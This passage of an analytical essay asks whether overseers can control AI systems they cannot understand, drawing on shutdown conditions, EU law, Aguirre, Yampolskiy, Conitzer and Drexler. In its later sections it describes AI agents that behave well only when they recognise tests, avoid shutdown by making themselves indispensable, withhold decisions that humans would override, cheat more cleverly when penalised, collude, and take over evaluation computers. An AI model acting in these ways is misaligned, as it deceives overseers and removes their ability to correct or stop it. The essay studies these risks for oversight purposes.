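- Vigilance: whenever E[U | I] < E[U with shutdown | I], the human asks for shutdown. Here I is the information available to her and E is the average outcome to expect. The system's policy has to ensure that she does this, so it must not, for example, hide bad news from her.
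- Caution: E[U with shutdown] ≥ 0. Shutting the system down leaves her no worse off than the neutral level, on average.

Together, vigilance, obedience and caution guarantee that the system does not harm the human on average. Whenever stopping would be better, a vigilant human asks the system to stop, and an obedient system does. The rest of the time, letting it run is at least as good as stopping it. The human therefore does at least as well as if the system had always shut down, and caution means that always shutting down would have been acceptable.

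Formally, an overseer needs to know almost nothing. Carey and Everitt observe that a human can be vigilant with any amount of information, because she can always ask for shutdown. Knowing more about what the system will do lets her ask less often. They also define all three conditions by the system's behavior and its consequences, so a tester doesn't need access to the system's internal workings.

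The averages in the vigilance condition are those the system's actual policy would produce, but the human may be wrong about that policy. A director who decides sensibly from mistaken beliefs about the agent can therefore still fail to be vigilant. The condition requires her to stop the agent at the right times but leaves open how she can recognise them.

Some invented figures illustrate this for the hotels. Compared with having staff place the orders, the agent saves €10,000 in a good month and loses €50,000 in a bad one. If one month in ten is bad and the director cannot tell which, running the agent gains €4,000 a month on average, so a vigilant director can leave it on. If one month in five is bad, she loses €2,000 a month on average and has to keep it off. But if an early sign revealed every bad month, she could switch the agent off only in those months and, at that rate, gain €8,000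 a month on average. An overseer who knows very little can therefore be safe, but she may have to do without the system. She also needs a fair idea of how often it fails, which she cannot get from a few months without failures if failures are rare.

The other two conditions, obedience and caution, depend on practical details. If the agent has passed some of its work to a second agent that goes on buying, switching off the first does not achieve obedience. If the chain has dismissed its human buyers, shutting the agent down leaves the hotels without supplies, which violates caution. The director can check for both problems by switching the agent off for a week, though a successful test does not prove that the agent would stop every time. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their standard is strict and expect existing methods to fall short of it in some cases. Vigilance and caution also depend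 on what the human really values, which is hard to write down.

On this account, good results are not enough for control. Carey and Everitt give the example of a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she asks. It has inferred her preferences so accurately that it still shuts down whenever that would be better for her. But it would disobey her even if she came to care about being obeyed for its own sake.

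### Being responsible for what the system does

Philosophers have reached a similar conclusion about good results by asking when a human is morally responsible for a machine's actions. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about weapons that select their own targets. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, says the purpose of such control is to avoid responsibility gaps, situations where no moral agent is responsible for what happened. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two necessary conditions for it.

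The first condition, called tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it and to the relevant facts in its environment, so that it would have acted differently if these had been different. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury responds to temperature but not to humidity.

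Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure of tracking with a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did very well on new pictures, but it relied on the background. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, so it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf.

The tracking condition does not exclude opaque systems. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly allow for machine learning if the system responds reliably enough for its purpose. But they require it to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive, so somebody must be able to show this. A tester can do so from outside by running the program on pictures of huskies in snow and wolves on grass. If she cannot find out which features of a picture the program uses, however, she has to guess which ones, such as snow, to vary.

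The director is in the same position. She can send the agent pairs of invented offers that differ only in the supplier's record on forced labour, and see whether its choice changes. She can also make the agent's task easier. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that an automated car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if it has its own lane. A list of approved suppliers would work similarly, because an agent that can only buy from firms the chain has vetted doesn't need to respond to labour conditions.

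The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also be able to see that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think only the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. The two groups have the necessary knowledge between them, but no one person has all of it, so the weapon is not under meaningful human control.

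Control may not require anyone to understand the system's internal workings, since knowing its capabilities and effects may be enough. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues nevertheless count the "black-box nature" of AI among the obstacles to control, because it is harder to say who is responsible for the consequences of a system that its own programmer cannot explain or predict. In one of their examples, an employer uses software to score video interviews by the candidates' facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. The employer sets the pass mark but receives no explanation of the scores. Like a bank that cannot explain why its model refused a loan, the employer is responsible for using the software but would struggle to defend any single rejection.

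The purchasing agent passes the tracing test if the director knows what it does badly and accepts responsibility for its orders. It fails if the developer knows that false claims easily mislead the agent but assumes that customers check them, while the director assumes that the developer has solved the problem. A phone call between the director and the developer might correct these assumptions, but a better explanation of the agent's computations would not.

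Meaningful human control does not guarantee good conduct either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war may have full control of it, and is to blame for the result. The same would be true of a director who chose the agent because it ignored forced labour.

### What European law requires an overseer to understand

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties for systems that it classifies as high-risk, such as those that identify people remotely by their faces. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official online text of the Act's provision on human oversight, sets out what the person assigned to oversee such a system must be able to do. The company that supplies the system has to make this possible, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". The overseer must be able to:

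- properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret that output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools and methods available;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state.

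Only the first three of these concern understanding, and none of them expressly requires an explanation of how the system computes its output. The first is close to the knowledge that tracing requires. The third is the most open to dispute, because correctly interpreting a risk score might mean knowing how often people with that score default, or knowing why this person received it. Because the article refers to the available tools, it seems to require no more understanding than current methods allow, and it may require more as interpretability improves.

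These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by the Union's product legislation. The same dates apply to Article 13, which covers transparency for these systems. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment also weakened a more general duty. Organisations that supply or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in it, and now have to take measures to help staff develop that literacy.

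The hotels' purchasing agent would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 14 would not bind the director. The article is still a useful standard to compare with the others.

### The knowledge each definition demands

| Standard | What the director has to know | Verdict on the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chin and colleagues | Which goals the agent can reach, how well it is meeting them, and enough about its habits to predict it | She controls maximum spending, and supply while conditions stay familiar |
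| Manheim and Homewood: control | Which orders to prevent, precisely enough to write a rule | Under control as far as the cap reaches |
| Manheim and Homewood: oversight | What each kind of failure looks like in the records | Adequate for failures that auditors can recognise |
| Carey and Everitt | When letting the agent run is worse than stopping it | Fails unless she stops it at the right times, the switch always works and staff can take over |
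| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven: tracking | How the agent's choices would change if the relevant reasons or facts changed | Unproven until somebody tests it |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven: tracing | What the agent can do, what its use may lead to, and that she is responsible for it | Satisfied if one person knows all of this |
| Article 14, by analogy | The agent's capacities and limits, the meaning of its output, and her own tendency to trust it too much | Stopping it is easy; interpreting its choices may not be |

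The director can meet several of these standards without an explanation of the agent's choices. She needs one most when she wants to correct the agent rather than stop it. Suppose the auditors notice that two thirds of the orders for cleaning products go to one firm. The agent may have learned that this firm delivers on time, in which case banning it would hurt the hotels. Or something in the wording of the firm's emails may be swaying the agent, in which case a ban would work only until a competitor copied the wording. The director could remove everything from the emails except prices and delivery dates and see whether the preference disappears. If it does, she has learned something about the cause without looking inside the model. Otherwise, she still has to decide whether to trust the agent's choice, override it or go back to placing the orders by hand.

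## The view that control fails without comprehension

The hotels' finance director can get by without understanding her purchasing agent because it only buys towels, the payment system caps its spending, and staff can take over if she switches it off. Several writers argue that such arrangements stop working as systems become more capable, until an overseer who can't follow what a system is doing has no real control over it. Most of them are writing about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, but some of their reasoning also applies to agents that companies run now.

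### The slow executive

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, defends this view in his 2025 essay *Control Inversion*. He says meaningful human control requires that people can understand what the system is doing, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that people could not have such control over a superintelligence, so whoever won a race to build one would not control it for long, if at all.

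The newsletter Import AI recounts his main analogy, in which a chief executive runs a human company but lives at one-fiftieth of its speed, so several working weeks pass for the company each time he sleeps. His staff mean well, but they can't keep stopping to wait for him, so they find ways to "route around" him until the company more or less runs itself.

As an invented example, if the company makes 100 decisions a day that he ought to check, it makes 5,000 in each of his days. At five minutes each, he can check only 96 in eight hours. He could ask his staff to send him only the most important 2%, but then his control would depend on how well they choose. He could also check a few of the others at random, which would probably reveal a common kind of mistake but miss a rare one.

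The analogy is more persuasive than a story about a rebellion because nobody in this company is disloyal. Aguirre made the same point in Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025), a podcast interview. He imagined working a thousand times faster than a boss who had asked him to invent a fusion reactor. He would have to wait hours or days to learn whether the boss wanted 10 gigawatts or 100, so he would probably decide for himself. Elsewhere Aguirre replaces the boss with a potted fern, which has left its loyal AI some notes and answers one question a week.

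Aguirre does not conclude that a superintelligence would have to be dangerous. He says that parents try hard to keep their children safe, yet we don't think the children control them. Employees may disagree with their chief executive about everything and still do what he says. Aguirre thinks people might survive a superintelligence if it cared about them as parents do, but they would have no more control over it than children have over their parents. The definition of control used here supports him on this, because a child who usually gets what she wants still can't correct or stop her parents.

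But his list of five properties makes part of the conclusion true by definition. If control includes comprehension, nobody controls a system they cannot comprehend. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) separates the two, defining comprehension as the ability to understand how a system works and what it will do, and instruction as the ability to tell it what to do. It defines control as the ability to keep or regain command of a situation, especially when comprehension or instruction has failed. Someone who unplugs a machine she doesn't understand has exercised control in this sense.

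The argument therefore depends on whether Aguirre's other four properties can hold without the first, comprehensibility. The slow executive can still close the company. He can also announce a new goal, but he can't easily tell whether the staff have adopted it, and the limits he sets may apply to a business the company left months ago.

It is also unclear that his problem is a lack of comprehension. He might understand any one of the 5,000 decisions if he had time to read about it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the limit on oversight is "not comprehension but verification bandwidth", meaning the human time available for checking. This seems right about the analogy, although comprehension and bandwidth are related. A decision that takes an hour to understand uses twelve times as much of his day as one that takes five minutes, so anything that made the company easier to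 follow would also let him check more of it.

Faster thinking does not make everything else faster. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that even a superintelligence could learn about the physical world only as fast as experiments run. It adds that mandatory waits for authorisation would slow such a system more than they slow people, because it has less idle time to absorb them. The builders of a fusion reactor, for example, can get questions answered by a supervisor while they wait for concrete to set. This reply is less convincing for software or persuasion, where an agent may have little to wait for. The paper also concedes that its measures cannot stop an agent that gets round them and acts before anyone responds.

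The blog post *What Success Might Look Like* describes nearly the same situation as Aguirre's but presents it as a happy one. Alice runs a company whose superintelligence works far beyond her comprehension. An assistant copy of it carries out her plans and tells her each morning how the research is going. She is better off than the slow executive only if the assistant tells her the truth about what matters to her, and she may have no way to find out whether it does.

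In his earlier essay Keep the Future Human, Aguirre accepts black boxes inside a larger system that people can monitor and understand, provided that no single box comes close to general human ability. If such a system acts by itself, he wants a guarantee that limits what it can do, in the form of a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. This requires evidence about the system's behaviour, which engineers can sometimes supply without explaining every part.

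### Guarantees that nobody can give

The slow executive could understand any one decision given enough time. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, argues that people could not understand every decision of an advanced AI, however long they had. The AI could not accurately explain some of its decisions, and people could not understand some of the explanations it did give. A complete account of a decision that depends on billions of numbers is about as long as the computation itself, and any shorter account leaves something out.

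Leaving things out often makes an explanation more useful. A doctor who tells a patient that she fainted because she stood up too quickly omits nearly everything about her body but still tells her how to avoid fainting again. So it matters whether the omitted details could change what the overseer should do. Søgaard's trade-off between length and accuracy suggests that, for some systems, every readable summary may omit such a detail. Whether this is true of a particular system has to be checked case by case and can't be inferred from the system's size.

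Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues that less intelligent agents cannot permanently control more intelligent ones, and that no kind of control is both safe and desirable. He distinguishes four kinds, which the hotels can illustrate. Suppose the director asks her agent for the cheapest towels it can get by Friday:

- Under explicit control, the agent takes her literally and buys towels too thin to use.
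- Under implicit control, it applies some common sense and buys the cheapest towels that will do.
- Under aligned control, it works out what she is really after, perhaps because a large wedding party arrives on Saturday, and buys good ones.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't need her request, because it decides for itself what is best for the hotels in the long run.

Each step makes a stupid result less likely but gives the director less say. For towels, the second or third kind seems acceptable, because she can see what arrived and complain. The trade-off becomes serious when the system's guesses about her interests are too sophisticated for her to check.

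*Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks arguments about AI risk into numbered premises, reconstructs Yampolskiy's argument that attempts to control a superintelligence permanently will fail. Keeping a superintelligence safe, he argues, would be like writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. Nobody has kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. Mathematical proofs about a program can approach certainty but never reach it, especially if the program modifies itself, and a mistake that destroys humanity could not be corrected. He therefore compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine.

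This shows that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, which is a weaker conclusion than it sounds. If a fatal failure has a constant 1% chance of happening each year, the probability of getting through a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the yearly chance is 0.01%, the probability is about 99%. Neither is a guarantee, but the difference would matter a great deal to anyone living in that century. The comparison with software also assumes that any bug would be fatal, but most complex programs run for years with unnoticed bugs.

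Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, similarly argues against the possibility of "complete control", which requires full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. People don't have this kind of control over their cars, their children or their tempers. Control as defined here allows some failures, so it may be possible even if complete control is not. Yampolskiy's best reply is that no failure rate is tolerable when one failure would end everything. That reply assumes the system is powerful enough to cause such a failure, so it depends on the system's power as much as its opacity.

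Yampolskiy's journal article *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* deals only with the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. He chooses it because a solution to the hardest version of the problem would help with the others. That is a good reason to study it, but a proof that nobody could control such a system would not show whether people can control simpler ones, such as the hotels' purchasing agent.

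### Ants that give instructions

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer assumes for the sake of argument that engineers can get a superintelligence to do what people want, and asks what people would tell it to do. He worries that it would have options that fit human concepts badly or not at all. Nobody can give a direct example of an option that no human could think of, so he imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and writes seven short memoirs in the voices of those humans.

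In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters, tasks that ants can grasp. When a disease strikes, these humans don't know what to do because they have never developed any science. In the second, the humans have more freedom and get great satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms. They release each anteater beside a colony so that they can spear it at once, but sometimes they are too slow to stop it. The ants could not have forbidden this in advance, because they have no concept of a farm.

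Conitzer then restricts the humans, and each restriction leaves the ants worse off. In the third memoir the humans may study disease in their spare time but keep doing the same jobs. In the fourth they may only pass on information, and they can convey where food is but not the theory of infection. In the fifth they may do only what ants would recognise, so they lead infected ants away from the colony but can't develop an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

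In the sixth memoir, the humans may do almost anything except alter what the ants hold sacred, and they fill Mars with laboratories devoted to protecting ant hills on Earth. In the seventh, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to decide what the ants would want if they understood modern physics, and sends some of them off in spaceships at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the council's question is meaningful, since ants that understood physics would no longer be much like ants.

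The ants are worse off than the slow executive, because neither more time nor full access to the humans' brains would help them. They have no concepts for describing what they would find there, so the humans' plans are essentially opaque to them in Humphreys's sense. The memoirs also show why this matters before anything has gone wrong. Someone who cannot conceive of the available options will have trouble setting a sensible goal, and an obedient system will pursue whatever goal she sets.

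The ants can recognise a dead ant, though the story makes little use of this. They could permit an antifungal without understanding it and see whether the colonies recovered. They could also notice that anteaters were turning up more often, though by then some ants would have been eaten. People often judge experts this way. A patient who doesn't know how an antibiotic works can still tell that her fever has gone. Judging by results is good enough when the results come quickly, the overseer can recognise them and the first mistake isn't fatal.

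Conitzer himself discusses several milder kinds of AI to which the analogy may not apply. A system might be better than people at everything, but a talented person could just about follow it on any one topic after a lifetime of study. People could still contribute to decisions. He doubts that AI will stop there, and notes that physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century. But they use quantum mechanics to build lasers, and they can tell when a laser doesn't work. He finds it more realistic that AI might become dangerous through a few special abilities, such as speed or engineering skill, while understanding the world less well than people in other ways. He thinks existing methods of directing AI may be worth pursuing for a system like that.

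### What a regulator can cancel

The executive, the fern and the ants are analogies, but Ashby's principle of requisite variety gives part of the view a mathematical form. Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, describe the principle with the slogan that only variety can destroy variety.

Suppose the weather pushes a greenhouse's temperature above its target by 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7 degrees each day, with all eight equally likely. Identifying the day's push takes three yes-or-no answers, because 2³ = 8, so the disturbance carries 3 bits of information. A cooler that measures the push exactly can subtract it and hit the target every day. If the sensor reports only whether the push is at least 4 degrees, the cooler gets 1 bit. Subtracting 4 degrees whenever the answer is yes leaves the greenhouse 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees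 too warm, all equally often, so 2 bits of variation remain.

No cleverer rule could leave less. Let D be the disturbance, R the cooler's response and E the outcome. H stands for uncertainty, measured in bits, and a vertical bar means "given that we know". I(D; R) is the amount of information that the response carries about the disturbance. Then

H(E) ≥ H(E | R) = H(D | R) = H(D) − I(D; R) ≥ 3 − 1 = 2 bits

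The first step holds because learning the response cannot, on average, make anyone less certain of the outcome. The second holds because, under any one response, each disturbance leads to a different outcome, so anyone who knows the response is as unsure of the outcome as of the disturbance. The third is the definition of I. The last holds because a cooler that reads one bit can't put more than one bit about the weather into its response, even if it has a thousand settings. A cooler with a perfect sensor and only two settings faces the same limit.

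Applied to AI, the argument is that more kinds of things can go wrong as a system grows, while a person's capacity to read and respond stays much the same. Even if the system reported every problem honestly, a person could take in only so many reports a day.

The second step of the proof assumes that different disturbances produce different outcomes under the same response, which is often false. If a machine has eight possible faults and can be stopped safely whichever one has occurred, stopping it produces the same outcome in all eight cases. The operator can eliminate all variation in the outcome without any information about which fault occurred. Stopping the machine also halts production, so a safe off-state is enough to avoid disaster but not to run the factory.

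Shutting a system down can also become unsafe. Carey and Everitt point out that a system can obey every shutdown instruction and still avoid being shut down by making itself indispensable, so that stopping it would do serious harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards.

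Most differences between outcomes may also be irrelevant to the overseer's goal. If the plants in the greenhouse tolerate an extra 3 degrees, the cooler with the poor sensor keeps them alive every day. The temperature still has 2 bits of variation, but the gardener has no reason to care. Many human goals are like this. The hotels need clean towels on Saturday and can ignore most of what happens between the order and the delivery.

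The figure of 3 bits also assumes that the eight disturbances are equally likely. If one occurs on 93% of days and each of the other seven on 1%, the disturbance carries about 0.56 bits, and the formula no longer rules out perfect regulation with a one-bit sensor. This may be less reassuring than it looks, because the formula measures variation, not harm. A rare catastrophe adds very little to H, and a greenhouse that is 30 degrees too hot every day has no variation.

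The law limits how finely an overseer can steer a system when she can detect only a few of the differences that matter to her, but it doesn't require her to detect them by looking inside the system. The cooler with the good sensor, for example, regulates the greenhouse perfectly without containing any information about what causes warm weather.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby's theorem, on which Chin and colleagues rely, is narrower than the way people often summarise it, which is that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. That summary makes the theorem seem to offer more support. The theorem concerns a regulator that keeps the uncertainty about the outcome, H(E), as low as possible and has no needless complication, such as choosing at random between two responses that lead to the same result. Conant and Ashby prove that this regulator's response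 is a function of the system's state, so it always does the same thing when the system is in a given state. They call this function a model.

For the greenhouse, the model is a list of eight entries, such as "if the push is 5 degrees, subtract 5", and need not describe clouds or sunlight. It can be much simpler than the system because a regulator can treat two states alike whenever the same response suits both. If one response were best in every state, a regulator that always gave that response would satisfy the theorem. A thermostat can contain this kind of model without understanding anything.

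The theorem is also about the best possible regulator, while an overseer needs only a good enough one. It does not specify how to discover the right list, either. The director who notices from the invoices alone that her agent overpays when short of time has found one entry.

Alicea and colleagues discuss systems that challenge the idea of a regulator closely matched to its system. One resembles a sandpile, which stays still while grains accumulate and then collapses in avalanches of unpredictable size. Each avalanche pushes the regulator off target, and it can recover only if enough time passes before the next one. An overseer whose AI agents go wrong in bursts has a similar problem, and a better list of responses would not give her more time to recover between bursts.

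The theorem does suggest a need to look inside the system in one case, when the state that calls for a different response is hidden. If an operator should leave an honest agent running and stop a deceptive one, but the two behave identically for now, no rule based on their behaviour can get both right.

### Good behaviour under observation

Aguirre told Clearer Thinking that part of the difficulty is making an AI truly care about what people care about, "rather than just acting as if" it does. The distinction matters because a system with other aims might behave well only while someone is watching, and recent models can often tell when they are being tested.

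Suppose an evaluator thinks an agent is equally likely to have good aims or bad ones. An agent with good aims never misbehaves, while one with bad aims misbehaves in a tenth of the tasks where it thinks nobody is watching and never where it thinks somebody is. If an agent with bad aims cannot recognise tests, it has only a 0.5% chance of passing 50 in a row (0.9⁵⁰), so a clean record would leave the evaluator almost certain that the agent's aims are good. If it recognises 95% of tests, it misbehaves in only one test in 200 and has a 78% chance of passing all 50. The same clean record reduces the probability of bad aims from 50% to only 44%. If it recognises every test, the probability stays at 50% however many tests the evaluator runs.

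These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why comprehension matters more in this argument than in the others. Extra time would not help the evaluator. Unless she can disguise her tests, she needs either evidence from inside the agent or limits that keep it harmless whatever its aims.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a system could have aims it needed to hide even if it didn't want to hurt anyone. A human who can override an agent might stop it from reaching its goal, so for almost any goal the agent does better if an override becomes less likely. This applies even to a system that wants people to flourish, because it can make them less likely to override it without harming them, for example by no longer mentioning decisions they would question.

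The argument holds only if the agent reasons well about its own goal, regards that goal as settled, and sees no value in being corrected. The last condition seems the weakest. If the purchasing agent treats the director's objections as evidence that it has made a mistake, it loses something useful when she stops objecting. An agent that is unsure of its own judgement therefore has a reason to keep her informed. But a more capable agent may need her advice less often, which would weaken this reason.

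It is also uncertain which kind of agent training produces. In the lecture series *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that current methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. This is to be expected if developers can penalise only the cheating they notice. An agent can avoid the penalty by stopping or by hiding its cheating better, so correction by someone who can't tell the difference may make agents that hide their cheating more common.

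Even so, the evaluator doesn't need to understand everything about the agent. She mainly needs to know whether it treats her tests differently from real work, which may be much easier to discover than how it chooses between suppliers. A bad agent also has to behave well in every test, including those it fails to recognise. Good conduct can still be poor evidence. How poor depends on how often the agent recognises a test and how careful it is when it isn't sure.

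### Present agents and far more capable ones

People can end up in the slow executive's position even without a superintelligence. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that agents working at superhuman speed and scale are already difficult to oversee, especially when they interact with one another, and that limited understanding of how they reason adds to the difficulty. Emergency switches and procedures for undoing an action may help little once an agent has done something irreversible. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) adds that managers who review a fast-changing system once a day will find out what it did only afterwards.

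For present agents, though, speed is largely the owner's decision. The hotels could make their agent wait for approval before placing any unusual order, and accept that they would miss some bargains. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes the lack of checking in AI development as a similar choice, made because checking takes time and the companies are racing each other. Aguirre also sees competition as part of the problem. A hotel chain that slows down its agent may lose business to one that doesn't, so it may be easier for a law to require the delay than for one director to choose it.

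The argument from strategic behaviour also applies now, in a weaker form. A clean record is less informative if a model sometimes recognises tests, but it would be worthless only if the model recognised almost every test and almost never slipped. Present systems do slip. Christiano describes an incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation. He thinks an attempt to take control from people would follow almost the same course, but says these agents did not come to see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

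Conitzer's ant analogy and Yampolskiy's claim about permanent control apply only to systems far more capable than today's. People often cannot follow how a present model arrived at a program or a chemical synthesis, but they can usually run the program or test the product. They would be like the ants only if they also could not judge the results. Nobody knows whether AI will get that far ahead, or how much warning people would have. The safety researcher interviewed by Reed (2026) expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. He thinks the leading companies' plans for keeping control could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

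If the gap did become that wide, control would depend on the system's willingness to be controlled. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that a superintelligence that accepted correction would be accepting constraints it could overcome. It might do so because its makers had given it the right values, or because it had concluded that keeping people's trust was worthwhile. Its overseers would have to rely on one of these being true, and they could not confirm it from good behaviour alone.

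Some critics conclude that people should not build such a system. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger thezvi argues that every other plan he knows of either ends with AI in charge or is at least as bad. He discusses Boaz Barak's view that people can stay in control by using AI systems to monitor other AI systems. People would then have to decide how far to trust monitors that may also be opaque to them.

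## The view that an opaque system can be controlled from outside

One answer to the worry about opaque monitors is that people don't have to trust any single monitor. They can limit what each system knows and can access, have systems check one another, and accept only results that pass a test. Most defenders of this view agree that neural networks are opaque and may stay that way, but think an overseer can often get the control she needs without looking inside them.

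### Limits around opaque parts

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) assumes that the workings of neural networks will often remain incomprehensible. But engineers decide where one component of a larger system ends and the next begins. They can choose what information each component receives, what task to train it for, how much memory and computing power it gets, and where its output goes. They can also monitor what passes between components.

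The hotel chain could split its purchasing among three models. The first would see catalogues and prices and propose three possible orders. The second would look for faults in them. A member of staff would pick one of the orders, and the third model would place it and do nothing else. None of the models would have the guests' names or the password to the bank account. Drexler points out that a component cannot pass on information it doesn't have, even if the components communicate in a code nobody can read. A clever component can infer some things it wasn't told, but it could not, for instance, work out the text of a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics.

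Engineers can also keep a model from learning while it performs tasks. If its weights stay fixed and it starts every task with an empty memory, it can't carry a plan from one task to the next unless somebody gives it a place to store one.

Drexler argues that, contrary to a common fear, optimising a system more strongly need not make it more dangerous. If developers set a limited task and penalise the system for side effects and for the resources it uses, stronger optimisation removes abilities that the task doesn't need, much as designing a car for racing leaves no room for a busload of passengers. A system asked to order bed linen for less than €5,000, due by noon, has little reason to accumulate money or influence, though it might if its goal were to make the hotels as profitable as possible for ever.

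Engineers can make some of a system's abilities easier to see by putting them in separate tools. Drexler argues that a system trained with an efficient outside tool will tend not to develop the same ability internally, so it has to call the tool whenever it needs that ability. He imagines a system that organises food production. Requests to a food preparation service would be normal, but a request to a service that synthesises neurotoxins should set off an alarm. Someone could respond to that alarm without knowing how the system represents food.

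Drexler expected abilities far from a component's task to be reliably absent, so that a translation system could not steer a vehicle. This fits present AI less well, because many companies now build their components from general models that can translate, write software and prove theorems. The model that proposes towels may therefore contain a great deal of knowledge about breaking into computers. The hotels can still control what information it receives about them and which accounts it can use, so their limits depend more on its access than on missing knowledge, and they have to withstand attempts to get past them.

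Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) extends the arrangement to large undertakings and to systems more capable than people. Competing models propose plans and criticise one another's. People choose a plan with advice from other systems that look for problems. Specialised agents carry out the steps within a budget and a schedule, while further systems monitor the agents and report to people. Every plan includes provisions for revising it, so correction is routine. Unlike Aguirre's slow executive, the people in this arrangement don't have to keep up with each decision, only with the plans.

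One objection is that the systems might collude. Drexler replies that collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely and interact repeatedly, so engineers can make it harder by using many different systems with opposing roles, few channels between them and no memory of earlier decisions. Collusion can then fail if a single critic reports a flaw.

Suppose each of five critics has a 20% chance of letting a dangerous flaw through, whether by mistake or on purpose. If they fail independently, the chance that all five let it through is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If they are copies of one model and always fail together, the chance is still 1 in 5. For real critics, it is probably somewhere in between, because different companies train their models on much of the same text. The hotels could estimate how often their critics fail together by planting flaws in proposals and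 counting how many get past all five, though they can only plant flaws that somebody has thought of.

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler grants that systems may game their targets or deceive their trainers, and that people may misuse them. He treats these as problems of engineering and government that do not follow inevitably from high ability. But his arrangement also needs people who can tell a good plan from a bad one, which Conitzer's ants could not do. How much this matters depends on whether people can check a result without understanding how the system reached it.

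### A proof that no person has read

The clearest example came from mathematics in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function ζ that is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. It states that if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2.

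The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical arguments that a computer can check. Just reading it, at ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, would take a person about 16 years. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge said he was releasing the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

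The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day. (Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.) The communities had checked four things:

- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. Otherwise a valid proof might establish something easier. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published a formal statement more than a year earlier, and experts had vetted the version in Mathlib.
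- The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same file.
- The code proves that statement and no other. Two independent programs compared Alpöge's theorem with the one in Mathlib and found that they matched.
- The proof is valid. Several independent checkers accepted it.

People and models write Lean proofs in a shorthand, which a large part of Lean translates into a very small formal language. A much smaller part, the kernel, checks the translation, accepting a step only if it follows from what came before by fixed rules. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, a Spanish article about Lean, compares the kernel to an auditor who doesn't need to know a company's business, only whether its accounts add up. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one independently written checker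 checked the entire proof in less than 28 minutes.

The checkers could also be wrong. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* acknowledges that Lean has had bugs. But programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. Two of the checkers come with a mathematical proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. The communities also ran the checks on a plain copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original could not interfere.

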